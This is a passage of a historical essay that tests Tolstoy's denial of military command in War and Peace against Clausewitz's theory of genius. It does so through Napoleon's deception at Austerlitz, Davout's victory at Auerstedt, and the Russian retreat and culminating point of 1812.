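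Gaddis also finds that Clausewitz and Tolstoy saw invasion in a similar way. Clausewitz argued that an attacker weakens as he advances, until he passes a point after which his success works against him. Gaddis thinks Tolstoy makes this point even better than Clausewitz does, through the slow, old Kutuzov. He adds that George Kennan, an American diplomat who knew Tolstoy's work well, read Clausewitz in 1946 and drew on the same idea when he devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union. Andrei would not have predicted that a strategist could have knowledge useful enough to guide policy.

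Gallie (1978), in *Philosophers of peace and war*, considers Clausewitz and Tolstoy alongside Kant, Marx and Engels as thinkers who helped explain what causes wars and whether peace is possible. Following Gallie, Sokolski describes Clausewitz's war as a process that runs by itself once it starts. A government begins it for a limited purpose, the plans fail, and the commanders persuade themselves that one more effort will decide the matter. Sokolski thinks this loss of control troubled Tolstoy as well. This view of war brings Clausewitz closer to Tolstoy's denial of command than his chapter on genius suggests, but he still held that a government and a good general could do something to keep a war to its purpose.

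Gaddis also thinks both men looked for the laws of history and failed to find them. Tolstoy wrote that a single free act by one man in a thousand years would destroy the possibility of any laws for mankind. Even so, he hoped historians might one day add up the tiny choices of millions of people, as mathematicians add up infinitely small quantities. Gaddis suggests the two were groping towards what scientists now call chaos and complexity, in which order and randomness exist together.

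If Gaddis is right about chaos, Andrei's argument has a problem. In a chaotic system a very small cause can have a very large effect, as in Andrei's good example of the coward whose shout sets a whole army running. But a general's order is also a cause, and usually a larger one than a shout. Unpredictability leaves a general with much less control over the result, but the result still depends on him. His decisions might matter a great deal and still turn out well or badly at random. In that case the commander effect would be large in every battle, but nobody would have a genius for command, and the generals who won one battle would be no more likely than the others to win the next.

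## Austerlitz in 1805 and Auerstedt in 1806: victory with Napoleon and without him

Austerlitz, fought on 2 December 1805, is the best single case for military genius, because Napoleon told his soldiers the evening before what mistake the enemy would make. But no single battle can show that a general would win the next one. Ten months later, at Auerstedt, one of his marshals beat the main Prussian army without him and against much worse odds.

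### The trap

Napoleon forced an Austrian army to surrender at Ulm in October 1805 and then took Vienna, but by late November he was in some danger. He needed troops to guard his long supply line, Prussia might join his enemies, and another Austrian army might come up from Italy. The Russians and the remaining Austrians had joined forces at Olmütz in Moravia. Napoleon needed a battle soon, but Kutuzov, their commander, wanted to keep retreating towards the Carpathians, where the French would have gone hungry.

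Napoleon therefore tried to look beatable. He put about 53,000 men where the Allies could see them, against an Allied army of up to 89,000, and kept more troops within a forced march or two. He sent General Savary to Allied headquarters with the message that Napoleon would rather avoid a battle, and had him look around. He had Marshal Soult abandon the Pratzen Heights, the gentle hills in the middle of the future battlefield, and make the withdrawal look disorderly. Then he asked to meet the tsar. The tsar sent an aide, Prince Dolgorukov, and Napoleon acted nervous in front of him.

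Tolstoy has Dolgorukov explain afterwards that Napoleon must fear a battle, because he asked for an interview and retreated, which is unlike him. The reasoning is plausible, but Napoleon did both so that someone like Dolgorukov would draw this conclusion. Prince Andrei later says that no commander can foresee the enemy's intentions, but Napoleon did not have to foresee them entirely, since he had helped to form them.

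Napoleon's army stood behind a stream called the Goldbach, facing the heights. He kept his right wing, at the southern end, deliberately weak. The road to Vienna lay behind it, so the Allies would want to break through there. If they sent enough men down from the heights, they would weaken their own centre, and he could attack it with troops he had hidden in low ground. Marshal Davout was to bring men up from Vienna and hold the right, with 5,000 at first and 12,500 later, against an Allied left wing of about 43,000.

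According to Napoleon & Empire's *Battle of Austerlitz*, the French had 73,100 men and the Allies 85,700. Outside the southern end of the field, the French had about 60,600 men against 42,700. Clausewitz thought a general shows his talent by bringing superior numbers to the decisive point, and Napoleon did so here with the smaller army.

In his proclamation to the troops, which Tolstoy prints in full, Napoleon said that the Russians would try to march round his right and would "expose a flank to me" in doing so. This is awkward for Tolstoy's later claim that people remember only the orders that happened to fit events. Officers read the proclamation to the army the night before the battle, so nobody picked it out afterwards. Generals always promise victory, so the promise is weak evidence, but Napoleon also named the enemy's manoeuvre and said why it would go wrong.

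Napoleon's foresight had limits. Lombarès (1947), in *Devant Austerlitz, sur les traces de la pensée de l'Empereur*, traced the plan from its first sketches in late November to the changes Napoleon made during the battle. The introduction to the Czech edition credits him with demolishing the legend that Napoleon perfectly foresaw the Allies' movements and mistakes. Napoleon became sure only on 1 December that the Allies meant to go round his right. He also told his marshals to return at half past seven the next morning for new orders, which would depend on what the enemy did overnight. This does little to undermine Clausewitz, who expected a good general to revise his plan as he learned more.

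### Weyrother reads his disposition

Franz von Weyrother, the Austrian chief of staff, wrote the Allied plan. The main columns would come down from the heights, cross the Goldbach around the villages of Telnitz and Sokolnitz, and attack the French flank. Bagration would guard the northern end, with the Russian Imperial Guard in reserve. Kutuzov opposed fighting at all, but the tsar preferred Weyrother's advice. Kutuzov kept the title of commander but controlled only one column. Weyrother had also drawn up the Austrian plans for Rivoli in 1797 and Hohenlinden in 1800, both disasters. By Clausewitz's standard of average results this was a poor record, though a staff officer depends on the generals who carry out his plans.

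Tolstoy places the council of war on the night before Austerlitz. Weyrother arrives spattered with mud and spends more than an hour reading out his battle plan, column by column, in a loud, monotonous voice. General Buxhoeveden, who is to lead the main attack, stares at a candle. Dokhturov conscientiously notes down the names of villages. Langeron, a Frenchman in Russian service, twirls a snuffbox and mutters "A geography lesson!" Kutuzov sleeps in a low chair, and Tolstoy says he really is asleep.

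Langeron objects that the plan assumes the enemy's position is known when the enemy is moving, and that Napoleon may attack first. Weyrother replies that Napoleon would have attacked already if he could, and that he has forty thousand men at most. Napoleon had nearly twice that. Weyrother has also heard noise from the French camp and thinks the French are either retreating, which is all he fears, or changing position, which would alter nothing. In the next chapter, the noise turns out to be soldiers cheering Napoleon as he rides among them by the light of burning straw.

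Much of this scene is history. The real Langeron recorded that Weyrother read like a college teacher giving a lesson to young scholars, and that Kutuzov was half asleep at the start and soundly asleep before the end. Langeron had reasons to be unkind. Langeron, Stutterheim and Kutuzov's *Journal inédit de la campagne de 1805* (1998) prints together three eyewitness accounts of the campaign, all by officers on the losing side, and Weyrother died eleven weeks after the battle, so he was easy to blame. But his plan was still bad, because it didn't allow for the French moving.

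In the chapter before Kutuzov's sleep, Tolstoy gives him a motive for it other than the wisdom that dispositions decide nothing. Kutuzov opposes this particular battle. He says he expects to lose it, and that he asked the grand marshal of the court to tell the tsar so. The grand marshal answered that he was busy with rice and cutlets and that Kutuzov should look after military matters himself. Kutuzov turns out to be right. Had the tsar listened to him, the Allies would have gone on retreating and there would have been no Austerlitz.

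Prince Andrei attends the council with a plan of his own but gets no chance to explain it. He goes out into the fog wondering whether tens of thousands of men must risk their lives because of "court and personal considerations". His question makes sense only if a better decision at headquarters could have saved some of them. By 1812 he thinks all plans are equally good and bad, which would have given him no reason to worry about the choice of plan.

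Tolstoy's narrator also leaves the power of command unsettled in the 1805 chapters. On the eve of Austerlitz he compares the army to a tower clock. Activity at the tsar's headquarters is the first movement of the main wheel, which turns the other wheels until the hands move. Tolstoy wants to show that the men do not understand what they are part of, and that all their passions move the hand of history only slightly. But because the main wheel drives the others, the comparison gives headquarters more power than leaders have in the second epilogue, where they are only the wave in front of a ship.

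### Fog

The Allied columns set off before dawn in thick fog. Tolstoy describes regiments marching cheerfully for an hour and then standing still for another, because headquarters has ordered several thousand Austrian cavalry to the other flank, across their path. The soldiers blame the Germans. By the time they stumble on the French at the stream, they are late and sullen and cannot see their own officers. The real Allied columns lost time in much the same way, when Prince Liechtenstein's cavalry had to cross the infantry's path. The delay illustrates friction as well as any example in *On War*.

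The same mist helped Napoleon by hiding about 16,000 men of Soult's corps, who were waiting below the heights. The Allies would have seen them if it had cleared early, but if it had lingered, Napoleon could not have seen when the Allies left the heights. By luck, it stayed in the valley and thinned on the hills.

But Napoleon still had to use the luck. At about a quarter to nine he saw that the Allied centre was weak and asked Soult how long his men would need to reach the top. Soult said less than twenty minutes. Napoleon waited about another quarter of an hour, while more of the enemy marched down, and then gave the order to attack.

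Tolstoy's account of Austerlitz is surprisingly generous to Napoleon, who sits motionless on a small grey horse above the mist and watches the Russian bayonets disappear into it. He concludes from the sound of wheels in the night, the outposts' reports and the disorder of the columns that the Allies think he is far away, and that their centre is already weak enough to attack. "His predictions were being justified," Tolstoy writes. Napoleon still waits, then takes off a glove and signals to the marshals. This is very close to Clausewitz's coup d'oeil, including the choice of the moment, which Clausewitz found harder to explain.

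The essay *The Battle of Austerlitz in War and Peace* argues that Tolstoy still does not do justice to his sources or to the French army's preparation. It says he wants to condemn Napoleon as a petty man who merely "attempts to give orders", and fully crediting the preparation would weaken that portrait. This criticism is fair, although Tolstoy gives Napoleon more credit in this chapter than he does later. Many of the French had trained for long periods in the camps on the Channel coast. Davout's men covered about 110 kilometres in 48 hours to reach the battlefield, and the first of them arrived as the Allies were driving the French out of Telnitz.

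The attack on the heights was harder than in the legend, because the delays had left some Allied troops up there. In Tolstoy's version, Kutuzov holds the fourth column back at the village of Pratzen until the tsar rides up and asks why he is not starting. The real Kutuzov also wanted to stay on the heights, but the tsar ordered him off. The troops who remained fought for more than an hour and at one point pushed a French division back down the slope before it returned with a bayonet charge. If the Allied plan had run on time, Soult would have found the hills emptier, so friction helped the Allies that morning. After beating off a counterattack by the Russian Guard, Napoleon turned part of his centre south against the columns still fighting in the valley.

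### "Almost equal to ours"

Tolstoy's Prince Andrei claims on the eve of Borodino that the French losses at Austerlitz were "almost equal to ours", and that the Russians gave up early because they had nothing to fight for in Austria.

The figures do not support him. Napoleon & Empire puts French losses at 1,500 killed and 7,000 wounded, and Allied losses at 16,000 killed, wounded or missing and 11,000 taken prisoner. The Allies therefore lost more than three times as many men, 27,000 against 8,500. Other estimates put French losses at about 9,000 and Allied losses as high as 36,000.

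Even without prisoners, the Allies lost nearly twice as many men as the French. Prince Andrei could argue that prisoners should not count, because men surrender after a battle is lost. But his claim that losses were "almost equal" is arguable only if one also accepts an unverified figure from Marshal Bernadotte, a hostile witness who later fought against Napoleon. Bernadotte put French losses at up to 12,000, compared with 16,000 for the Allies without the 11,000 prisoners.

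Tolstoy's own account of Austerlitz in *War and Peace* contradicts his denial of command. By five in the evening, the French have taken more than a hundred guns, one Russian corps has surrendered and other columns have lost half their men. Dolokhov's regiment has been reduced to its commander, Dolokhov and about ten soldiers.

Tolstoy is more careful with the famous end of the battle, where his suspicion of official reports served him well. Russians fled across frozen ponds, and French gunfire broke the ice. Some accounts say as many as two thousand drowned, while Tolstoy has some forty men on the ice when it collapses. When the French drained the ponds a few days later, they reportedly found two or three human bodies and about 150 horses.

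A weaker version of Prince Andrei's argument is consistent with the figures. An army usually suffers most of its losses after it breaks, so the two sides' losses may have been equal when the Russians began to run, even if the final totals were not. But not all the Russians ran early. The columns in the valley fought for most of the day, and one of their generals, Przybyszewski, reported that many of his men had fought from seven in the morning until four in the afternoon and had no cartridges left.

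Prince Andrei remembers the panic on the heights, where he fell. In Tolstoy's scene, Kutuzov's staff are looking through a field glass for the French, who are supposed to be a mile and a half away, when a dense French column appears five hundred paces below them. Amid smoke and firing, somebody shouts "Brothers! All's lost!" and everyone runs. In his later account Prince Andrei keeps the shout and leaves out the French column. The men lost heart because the enemy had surprised them, and Napoleon had spent a week arranging the surprise. The spirit of the army, Tolstoy's unknown x, fell within minutes because of something the opposing commander had done, so in this case spirit and generalship are not rival explanations.

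The claim that the Russians lost at Austerlitz because they had nothing to fight for is also weak. They had no more to fight for at Schöngrabern two weeks earlier, yet Prince Andrei reckoned that five thousand of them were worth thirty thousand there. The French were not defending their homes either, although Napoleon had promised them that a victory would end the campaign.

Prince Andrei also forgets his own part at Austerlitz. Kutuzov points at a wavering battalion, and Prince Andrei seizes its standard and runs forward alone. After a few steps one soldier follows, then another, then the whole battalion. He falls before he can see whether the charge succeeds.

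### Davout at Auerstedt

Prussia stayed out of the war of 1805 and went to war the next year with Saxony as its only ally on the battlefield. On 13 October 1806 Napoleon found a large force under Prince Hohenlohe on the plateau above the town of Jena and mistook it for the main Prussian army. The main army, which was larger, was marching away past the village of Auerstedt, some fifteen miles to the north, under the Duke of Brunswick and accompanied by the king. Napoleon had ordered Davout to circle round and attack the Jena army from behind, which sent Davout's single corps into the path of the main army.

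A French *corps* was a small army with its own infantry, cavalry, guns and staff. It could march on its own road, which made the men easier to feed, and in a good position it could hold out for about a day until another corps came to help. No other corps joined Davout at Auerstedt. His leading division met the Prussians in the fog near the village of Hassenhausen and formed squares, blocks of infantry with bayonets facing out on every side, against General Blücher's cavalry. The Prussian infantry arrived along a congested road and attacked one division at a time, while Davout's other two divisions came up on either side of the first. During the morning a bullet mortally wounded Brunswick. The king was on the field but neither took firm control nor appointed anyone else to do so, and the Prussians left most of a large reserve unused. Around midday the king ordered a retreat, meaning to join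 Hohenlohe, whom Napoleon was defeating at the same time.

The figures for 1806 vary between historians, and those below are rounded.

| Battle | French strength | Enemy strength | French losses | Enemy losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austerlitz | 73,100 | 85,700 | 8,500 | 27,000, including 11,000 prisoners |
| Jena | 96,000 by the end of the day, of whom about 54,000 fought | 53,000, including 15,000 who came late | 5,000 to 7,500 | 25,000, including 15,000 prisoners |
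| Auerstedt | 27,000 | 50,000 to 63,000 | 7,000 | 13,000, including 3,000 prisoners |

We can learn little about genius from Jena, because Napoleon had far more men within reach than Hohenlohe, and Clausewitz thought that a large superiority in numbers was normally enough to win. Auerstedt is much more remarkable. Davout was a corps commander acting on a mistaken order, yet by the higher estimate of Prussian strength he won against odds that Clausewitz thought only Frederick had overcome in modern Europe.

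Auerstedt would have been a better example for Prince Andrei. The French lost about a quarter of their men there, while the Prussians lost about 10,000 killed and wounded, between a sixth and a fifth of theirs, yet the Prussians decided that they had lost and gave up. But the king made that decision, not a frightened soldier in the ranks, and his men had more to fight for than the Russians at Austerlitz, since their own kingdom was at stake and their king was watching.

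When Davout's messenger told Napoleon about the battle, Napoleon reportedly replied that the marshal, who was very short-sighted, must have been seeing double. He soon accepted the news and later made Davout Duke of Auerstedt. His official bulletin, however, described the two fights as a single battle of Jena, with Davout on the right wing. A historian who trusted it would think Napoleon had directed the defeat of the main Prussian army, when he had not known where that army was. The bulletin is a strong example of what Tolstoy disliked about commanders' reports.

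### Clausewitz on his own defeat

Clausewitz fought at Auerstedt as a captain and for a time commanded part of the rear guard in the retreat. The historian Moran (2010) thinks Clausewitz felt more strongly about this campaign than about any other military episode of his life. Clausewitz explained the defeat twice, in different ways.

In articles he published early in 1807, Clausewitz presented Prussia's 1806 campaign as an honest, brave effort against a much stronger enemy. He feared that the rest of Europe would judge Prussia harshly because of its old military reputation. He also approved of the Prussian advance, arguing that a weaker army could best multiply its strength by attacking before the enemy was ready.

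About fifteen years later, Clausewitz wrote that Prussia "was wrecked by its institutions". He now blamed a government that had missed the chance to fight beside Austria and Russia in 1805 and had to face France without them a year later. The army followed habits from Frederick's time, and he even complained about the quality of the rope in the arsenals. Prussia could hardly surprise Napoleon, who was already advancing in search of a battle. Even a victory would have achieved little, since Napoleon had other armies and Prussia could not have replaced its losses in time to fight the next one. The state had trained only a small part of its people for war, so it could not retreat and defend the country step by step, and it threw away its only army in an attack.

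Moran thinks this indictment is clear-sighted about the politics but too scornful. Clausewitz also had a reason to make the old institutions look bad, because he belonged to the group of officers who reformed the army after 1806 and their failings strengthened the case for reform. Even so, the second account better fits Auerstedt, where he fought. An overwhelming enemy might explain the loss of the war, but in that battle the Prussians outnumbered the French by about two to one.

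Clausewitz wrote the chapter on genius, so it is striking that he explained the defeat he knew best mainly by institutions. He also wrote sharp portraits of the Prussian leaders, and described the senior general at Jena as "suited to carry out the orders of others". Moran argues that the institutions had brought these men to the top. On this view organisation and generalship are hard to separate, because a state that promotes the wrong people will have bad generals. Clausewitz could also put a commander first when he thought the case called for it. In a study of Gustavus Adolphus, the Swedish king of the Thirty Years' War, which he wrote after returning to Berlin in 1807, he called the "subjective forces" in the king's mind the most decisive influence on the Swedish army's actions.

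### Design, corps and opponent

Auerstedt shows that a French corps could win a great victory when Napoleon was absent and wrong about where the enemy was, so some of the credit for Austerlitz belongs to his army. Davout's corps, which won at Auerstedt, had also held the right wing at Austerlitz. The French corps were permanent, and their commanders knew how to act on a general intention. The Russians had no permanent formation larger than a regiment, so Weyrother had to assemble columns for the battle and tell each one where to march, which helps to explain why his briefing resembled a geography lesson.

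Organisation alone does not explain the French victory at Auerstedt. Bernadotte's corps, about 20,000 men, was between Jena and Auerstedt on 14 October and fought in neither battle. Davout had asked him for help, but Bernadotte followed his own reading of Napoleon's orders. The corps system gave both marshals freedom to act, and only Davout used it well. Auerstedt is therefore evidence against the idea that everything depended on Napoleon, but it is also evidence that commanders matter.

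Napoleon deserves some credit for Davout's victory too. He had organised the corps, trained many of the men and chosen the marshals, including Bernadotte. The commander effect would leave this out because it holds the troops equal. That is the right way to measure a general's judgment in the field, but it understates what a general who is also head of state can do for his army beforehand.

Napoleon's own design counted for most at Austerlitz. The French might well have beaten the Allies there under a merely competent general, given that they won at Auerstedt without him. But such a general would have been much less likely to tempt the Allies into attacking, put most of his outnumbered army against their weakest point, and beat them so badly that Austria left the war. The design worked because Napoleon faced a young tsar who wanted to fight and a planner who underrated him; Kutuzov would have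 refused the battle. This was not simply luck, since Napoleon had taken trouble to find out what such men would believe. At Auerstedt, by contrast, the Prussians attacked piecemeal, lost their commander and did not replace him, and Davout had done nothing to cause most of this.

Tolstoy could accept much of this history. The tangled columns, the bulletin, and Napoleon's belief that he had won the larger battle on 14 October when he had won the smaller one all fit his view. He could also point to Davout's infantry, who stood their ground while losing a quarter of their number, and to the fortress of Stettin, where a garrison of about 5,000 surrendered to some 800 French cavalry two weeks after the battles. A collapse of spirit explains that surrender better than any difference in organisation or numbers. But the Prussians' spirit had not collapsed before the battles, and the obvious reason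 it did so afterwards is that they had lost them.

Tolstoy would have more trouble explaining the proclamation at Austerlitz and Davout's victory at Auerstedt. His best argument, that commanders are too far away to know what is happening, does not apply to Davout. Davout had only 27,000 men to direct and was close enough to see what his divisions needed. Tolstoy could reply that this makes Davout more like Rostov on his hill than a commander-in-chief. But Napoleon had more than 70,000 men at Austerlitz, and in Tolstoy's own account he could see the part of the field that mattered and gave his order in time.

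## The invasion of Russia in 1812

Napoleon invaded Russia in June 1812 with the largest army Europe had yet seen. He reached Moscow without losing a major battle, then lost nearly all the men he had led there. The campaign suits Tolstoy's argument very well. In writing about Austerlitz, Tolstoy had to explain how Napoleon foresaw so much. In Russia, Napoleon failed to foresee a disaster, and the Russians seem to have spent the summer resisting the retreat that saved them.

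### To Moscow and back

Clausewitz says that 600,000 men crossed the Niemen, the border river, in 1812. Elsewhere he gives 500,000, perhaps leaving out later reinforcements. Tolstoy's figure of 800,000 is too high. In *The Campaign of 1812* (2011), another edition of his history of the war, Clausewitz counts about 170,000 Russian regulars near the frontier and 10,000 Cossacks. Napoleon sent some corps to guard his flanks and led the main army himself.

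| Place and month | Main French army |
|---|---|
| The border, June | 300,000 |
| Vitebsk, July | 250,000 |
| Smolensk, August | 182,000 |
| Borodino, September | 130,000 |
| Moscow, September | about 100,000 |
| The border again, December | about 10,000 |

The first four figures come from Clausewitz. Tolstoy puts the French at about 100,000 after Borodino, and the engineer Charles Joseph Minard's 1869 chart of the campaign shows the same number reaching Moscow. The last figure also comes from Minard's chart.

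The main army was therefore 170,000 men smaller by the time it fought at Borodino. It lost perhaps 20,000 of them in combat, mostly around Smolensk, and Napoleon left others behind to hold towns and guard the road. Hunger, disease, exhaustion and desertion took most of the rest, probably more than 100,000 men. These losses happened in summer, so the Russian winter cannot explain them.

Clausewitz explains how a retreating army can wear down a stronger one without a battle. The retreating army marches towards its own stores and eats what the country has. The pursuers find trampled fields and muddy brooks, and have to bring their food after them over roads the retreating army has spoiled. A bigger army suffers more. A hundred thousand men need about twice as long as fifty thousand to assemble, march and make camp, "but there are only twenty-four hours in the day for both". Clausewitz thought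 Napoleon could not have just brought fewer men, though, because 50,000 could never have marched on Moscow.

The two main Russian armies, under Barclay and Bagration, joined at Smolensk in August. Napoleon attacked them there, Barclay retreated again, and the tsar gave the command to Kutuzov, who fought at Borodino on 7 September. The French lost roughly 30,000 men that day and the Russians more than 40,000. Kutuzov then retreated through Moscow. Napoleon entered the city on 14 September and found most of the inhabitants gone. Fires broke out almost at once and destroyed most of the city within a few days.

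Napoleon waited five weeks for a peace offer before leaving Moscow on 19 October. He tried to return by a more southerly route, which the armies had not stripped, and won a battle at Maloyaroslavets. But the Russian army still blocked his way, and he turned back to the ruined road he had come by. Clausewitz says that 50,000 men recrossed the border, but he means the corps on the flanks, most of whose men had never been near Moscow. Later estimates of the number of survivors are higher.

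### Did anybody plan the retreat?

In the first chapter of Book Ten of *War and Peace*, Tolstoy says the French army perished because it went deep into Russia late in the season without preparing for winter, and because the burning of Russian towns made the people hate the French. He insists that nobody foresaw this, since Napoleon did everything he could to reach Moscow and the Russians did everything they could to stop him. Historians later found hints in notes and letters of a plan to lure the French in, but Tolstoy replies that people had also made thousands of contrary guesses and forgot them once events proved them wrong.

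Tolstoy attributes the retreat to a series of petty motives. Bagration was slow to join Barclay because he did not want to serve under an unpopular foreigner whom he outranked, and both armies moved farther east in the meantime. Paulucci wanted the chief command and used his influence on the tsar against Phull's camp. A general whom Barclay sent to inspect a battlefield near Smolensk hated Barclay, so he spent the day with a friend and then criticized the site without having seen it.

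The historian Dominic Lieven gives a different account in *Russia Against Napoleon* (2009), which Publishers Weekly's review describes as a reinterpretation based on Russian archives. According to a review in Salon (2010), Russian agents in Paris reported in 1810 that Napoleon wanted a quick, decisive victory, and military intelligence the next year suggested the same. Alexander and Barclay, his minister of war, therefore planned a defensive war of at least two years, in which the army would at first avoid a big battle and retreat to stretch and weaken the French supply lines. Alexander explained this plan to the king of Prussia a year before the invasion. Alexander M. Martin, in his review of Lieven, also describes the retreat as the Russians' strategy, though a humiliating one.

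This evidence answers much of Tolstoy's complaint about hindsight. The plans date from before the war and come from the two men in charge when it began, so they are worth more than an officer's lucky guess. Gneisenau also decided at Vilna, before the fighting, that the only hope lay in how difficult the invasion would be for the French. Clausewitz recorded this afterwards, so Tolstoy could fairly distrust it, but he could not object to the tsar's own letters on that ground.

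However, evidence that the Russians planned to retreat does not show that they planned to retreat over five hundred miles and give up Smolensk and Moscow. Alexander's letter to the Prussian king described a withdrawal that would end in fortified camps, and the camp at Drissa was less than a third of the way from the border to Moscow. Tolstoy says that the Russians did not mean to go beyond it, and that the tsar reproached his generals for every further step. The plans Lieven describes are consistent with that.

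Clausewitz, who went on the Russian retreat, agrees with Tolstoy about it. He says it was "not the result of a well-matured plan". Each time the Russians were about to give battle, they decided that they were still too weak. He adds that if the Russians had to defend their country again, they would do deliberately what they had done largely without a plan in 1812.

Clausewitz also works out how a planned retreat might have gone. From Smolensk the Russians could have turned southeast towards Kaluga instead of continuing east to Moscow. By his count, Napoleon had 160,000 men at Smolensk. If Napoleon had sent 40,000 to Moscow, he would have had 120,000 left to follow the Russian army, and Clausewitz thinks only 90,000 of these would have remained by the time of a battle. The Russians would then have had 30,000 more men than the French and would probably have won, and Moscow might have escaped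 entirely. This estimate slightly favours the Russians, because it assumes that the smaller French force would have lost as many men on the march as the larger one really did. Clausewitz also admits that nobody at Smolensk could have thought of leaving the Moscow road, because supplies and reinforcements were coming along it, and that the Russians would never have forgiven a general who left the city uncovered.

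The fairest conclusion is that Alexander and Barclay planned a long war and the first stage of a retreat, and that the army improvised the rest. Tolstoy is right about the improvisation but wrong to infer that nobody was deciding anything. According to Clausewitz, a group of high-ranking men at Vilna wanted to fight on the frontier, even though they expected to lose, so that the enemy would not enter Russia unpunished. He is certain that this battle would have led to a completely different war. Early in August the Russians considered attacking the French in their scattered quarters near Vitebsk, and he thinks it fortunate that they lacked the courage. Both times, somebody in authority decided against fighting, or at least did not decide to fight.

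Tolstoy himself gives the best example, in the same chapter. He says that the Russians could not have avoided a battle if their armies had been united and someone other than Barclay had been in command. Tolstoy puts this down to Barclay's weak position, since a foreigner whom nobody trusted did not dare to risk much, but it still means that a different general would have produced a very different campaign. A few lines later he says that the tsar's visit to Moscow trebled the strength of the Russian army.

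### The culminating point

Tolstoy's claim that Napoleon did not foresee the danger is weaker, partly because Tolstoy does not stick to it. In the first chapter of *Book Ten* he accuses French historians of hindsight for saying that Napoleon feared to extend his line. Later in the book, to show that fighting at Borodino made no sense, he cites Napoleon's own historians as evidence that Napoleon knew the danger from Smolensk onwards and knew that taking Moscow would not end the war.

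Clausewitz thought Napoleon was taking a deliberate risk, and his idea of the *culminating point* explains what kind of risk it was. An attacker usually gets weaker as he advances. He has to besiege or watch fortresses and guard the road behind him. He loses men to battle and sickness, and his replacements have farther to come, while the defender falls back on his own supplies and raises new troops. Sometimes the enemy makes peace before the attacker's advantage runs out. More often the attacker reaches the culminating point, where he has just enough strength left to defend what he has taken and wait. If he goes beyond it, the balance tips against him, and Clausewitz says the counterblow is usually much more violent than the original attack.

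An attacker should not always stop early. Superior strength is only a means of winning, and a general who uses up the last of it to bring about the enemy's fall has used it well. But it is hard to know in advance whether the enemy will fall. Clausewitz says that the general has to guess whether the other side will crumble at the first damage or turn on him like a wounded bull. Meanwhile momentum carries him along, because it is easier to keep going than to stop. Most generals are too cautious and stop too soon, while the boldest often go too far.

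Clausewitz also expects genius to judge the culminating point well, but Napoleon, his usual example of a genius, misjudged it by hundreds of miles.

### Napoleon's gamble

Clausewitz nevertheless defends the march on Moscow. He thinks that nobody could conquer Russia and hold it with 500,000 men. It would yield only if its government lost courage or its people turned against one another, and Napoleon could bring that about only by striking at the centre. The critics who thought he should have stopped in Lithuania for the winter were asking him to start a second endless defensive war, like the one he already had in the west. Clausewitz suspects that the same critics would then have asked why Napoleon had lost his nerve when Moscow lay open to him. In his history of the campaign he adds that nobody could have been certain beforehand that the Russians would abandon Moscow and burn it, but that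 if they did, the war would fail however Napoleon conducted it.

In his chapter on criticism, Clausewitz compares 1812 with three earlier campaigns. Napoleon beat the Austrians at Austerlitz in 1805 and Wagram in 1809, and the Russians at Friedland in 1807, and each time the defeated emperor made peace. Clausewitz thinks these campaigns too would probably have ended in catastrophe if the emperors had refused. However skilled Napoleon was, "this last question addressed to fate" remained. Clausewitz still judges by the outcome, and says only that Napoleon misjudged his opponent in 1812. He refuses to conclude that the earlier victories were mere luck, or that the Russian campaign deserved to succeed like the others.

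If each of the four gambles had a three in four chance of success, Napoleon would have won all four less than a third of the time, so one failure does not show that he had lost his ability. But he would have won the first three about 42 per cent of the time, so those successes are weak evidence of a gift for judging opponents. Clausewitz uses the uncertainty to excuse the failure, and that uncertainty should also reduce the credit for the successes.

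There were also reasons to think the odds were worse in 1812. Clausewitz says that the terror of Napoleon's name had worn off by then, and that in 1797 nobody had yet discovered the secret of resisting to the bitter end. Yet according to a 1941 article in The Spectator, which cites Clausewitz, Napoleon kept saying that the tsar would make peace because he himself had taken care "never to offend him personally". Tolstoy opens *Book Ten* by saying that Alexander refused to negotiate because he felt personally insulted. At Austerlitz, Napoleon had predicted very well what Alexander would believe.

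Clausewitz thinks Napoleon carried out the plan badly, starting too late in the year, wasting lives by his tactics, taking too little care over food and his line of retreat, and staying too long in Moscow. Without these mistakes, Clausewitz thinks, Napoleon could have brought home 250,000 men instead of 50,000. The campaign would still have failed, since Alexander would still have refused peace. But on Clausewitz's estimate, Napoleon's decisions made a difference of 200,000 men, which a test that recorded only who won would miss.

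Clausewitz is less consistent about whether Napoleon could have won. In one chapter he says the campaign could not succeed because the Russian government stayed firm and the people stayed loyal. In another he says that if Napoleon had also destroyed the Russian army, peace would have been as certain as such things can be, and that Napoleon missed his chance. At Borodino his marshals asked him to send in the Imperial Guard, his best reserve, and he refused. If the chance was real, a better decision might have won the war, which would weaken Clausewitz's defence of Napoleon but strengthen his case for the importance of commanders.

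### Clausewitz's Kutuzov

Moran quotes Clausewitz's judgment of Kutuzov, which is severe about Borodino and then surprisingly favourable. Clausewitz spoke no Russian and did not feel entitled to contradict the Russian officers, who agreed that Kutuzov "counted for nothing" for most of the battle. Kutuzov sat in his headquarters while his aides came and went with bold proposals. Clausewitz calls Kutuzov's performance "anything but brilliant" and well below what his earlier career had promised. Barclay had been far more decisive.

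Yet Clausewitz was not sure that Barclay would have been the better choice. Kutuzov probably did not expect to win at Borodino, and fought because the court, the army and the country demanded it. But he "knew his Russians and understood how to treat them". After the battle he boldly claimed victory, announced that the French army was about to collapse, and let everyone think until the last moment that he would fight again for Moscow. The confidence this created was artificial but had some basis, because the French really were in a miserable state. Clausewitz concludes that Kutuzov's frivolity and salesmanship were "far more useful than Barclay's honesty would have been".

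Tolstoy's Kutuzov is as passive at Borodino as Clausewitz's. He agrees to some proposals and turns down others, and he seems to pay less attention to the reports than to the faces and voices of the men who bring them. But Tolstoy treats this as wisdom and rejects the charge that Kutuzov was a liar, while Clausewitz thinks Kutuzov misled people and counts it in his favour. Clausewitz's version is more believable, since an army that had lost more than 40,000 men in a day might not have felt victorious unless someone told it that it had won.

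### What the generals could and could not change

Napoleon's ability did not spare his army the long march to Moscow or keep its horses fed. The Russians were better placed for this kind of war and managed it better. According to the Kirk Center's review of Lieven's *Russia Against Napoleon*, Russian supply worked astonishingly well, while the French made their shortages worse by mismanagement. Russia could also replace its losses, and it had plenty of good horses, which Lieven half seriously calls the greatest heroes of the war. This supports the view that organisation matters more than genius or spirit.

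The review in TriQuarterly reads Lieven as mostly agreeing with Tolstoy. On this reading, leaders are "focal points" in coordination games, where each person wants to do whatever the others are doing. Soldiers are safer advancing together or retreating together than if some advance and others retreat, and everyone knows from a leader's order which to do. Someone other than Napoleon could have given the order, and it works only if the men are roughly willing to follow it.

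This describes some of what leaders do, but it does not fit the retreat, in which Barclay led the army away from a battle that most of it wanted. Tolstoy himself says that Barclay abandoned Smolensk against the wishes of the emperor and the whole people. If the men's spirit had decided, the Russians would have fought at the frontier in June, or to the end at Smolensk, and might well have lost the war. Barclay overruled that spirit, although he lost his post for it.

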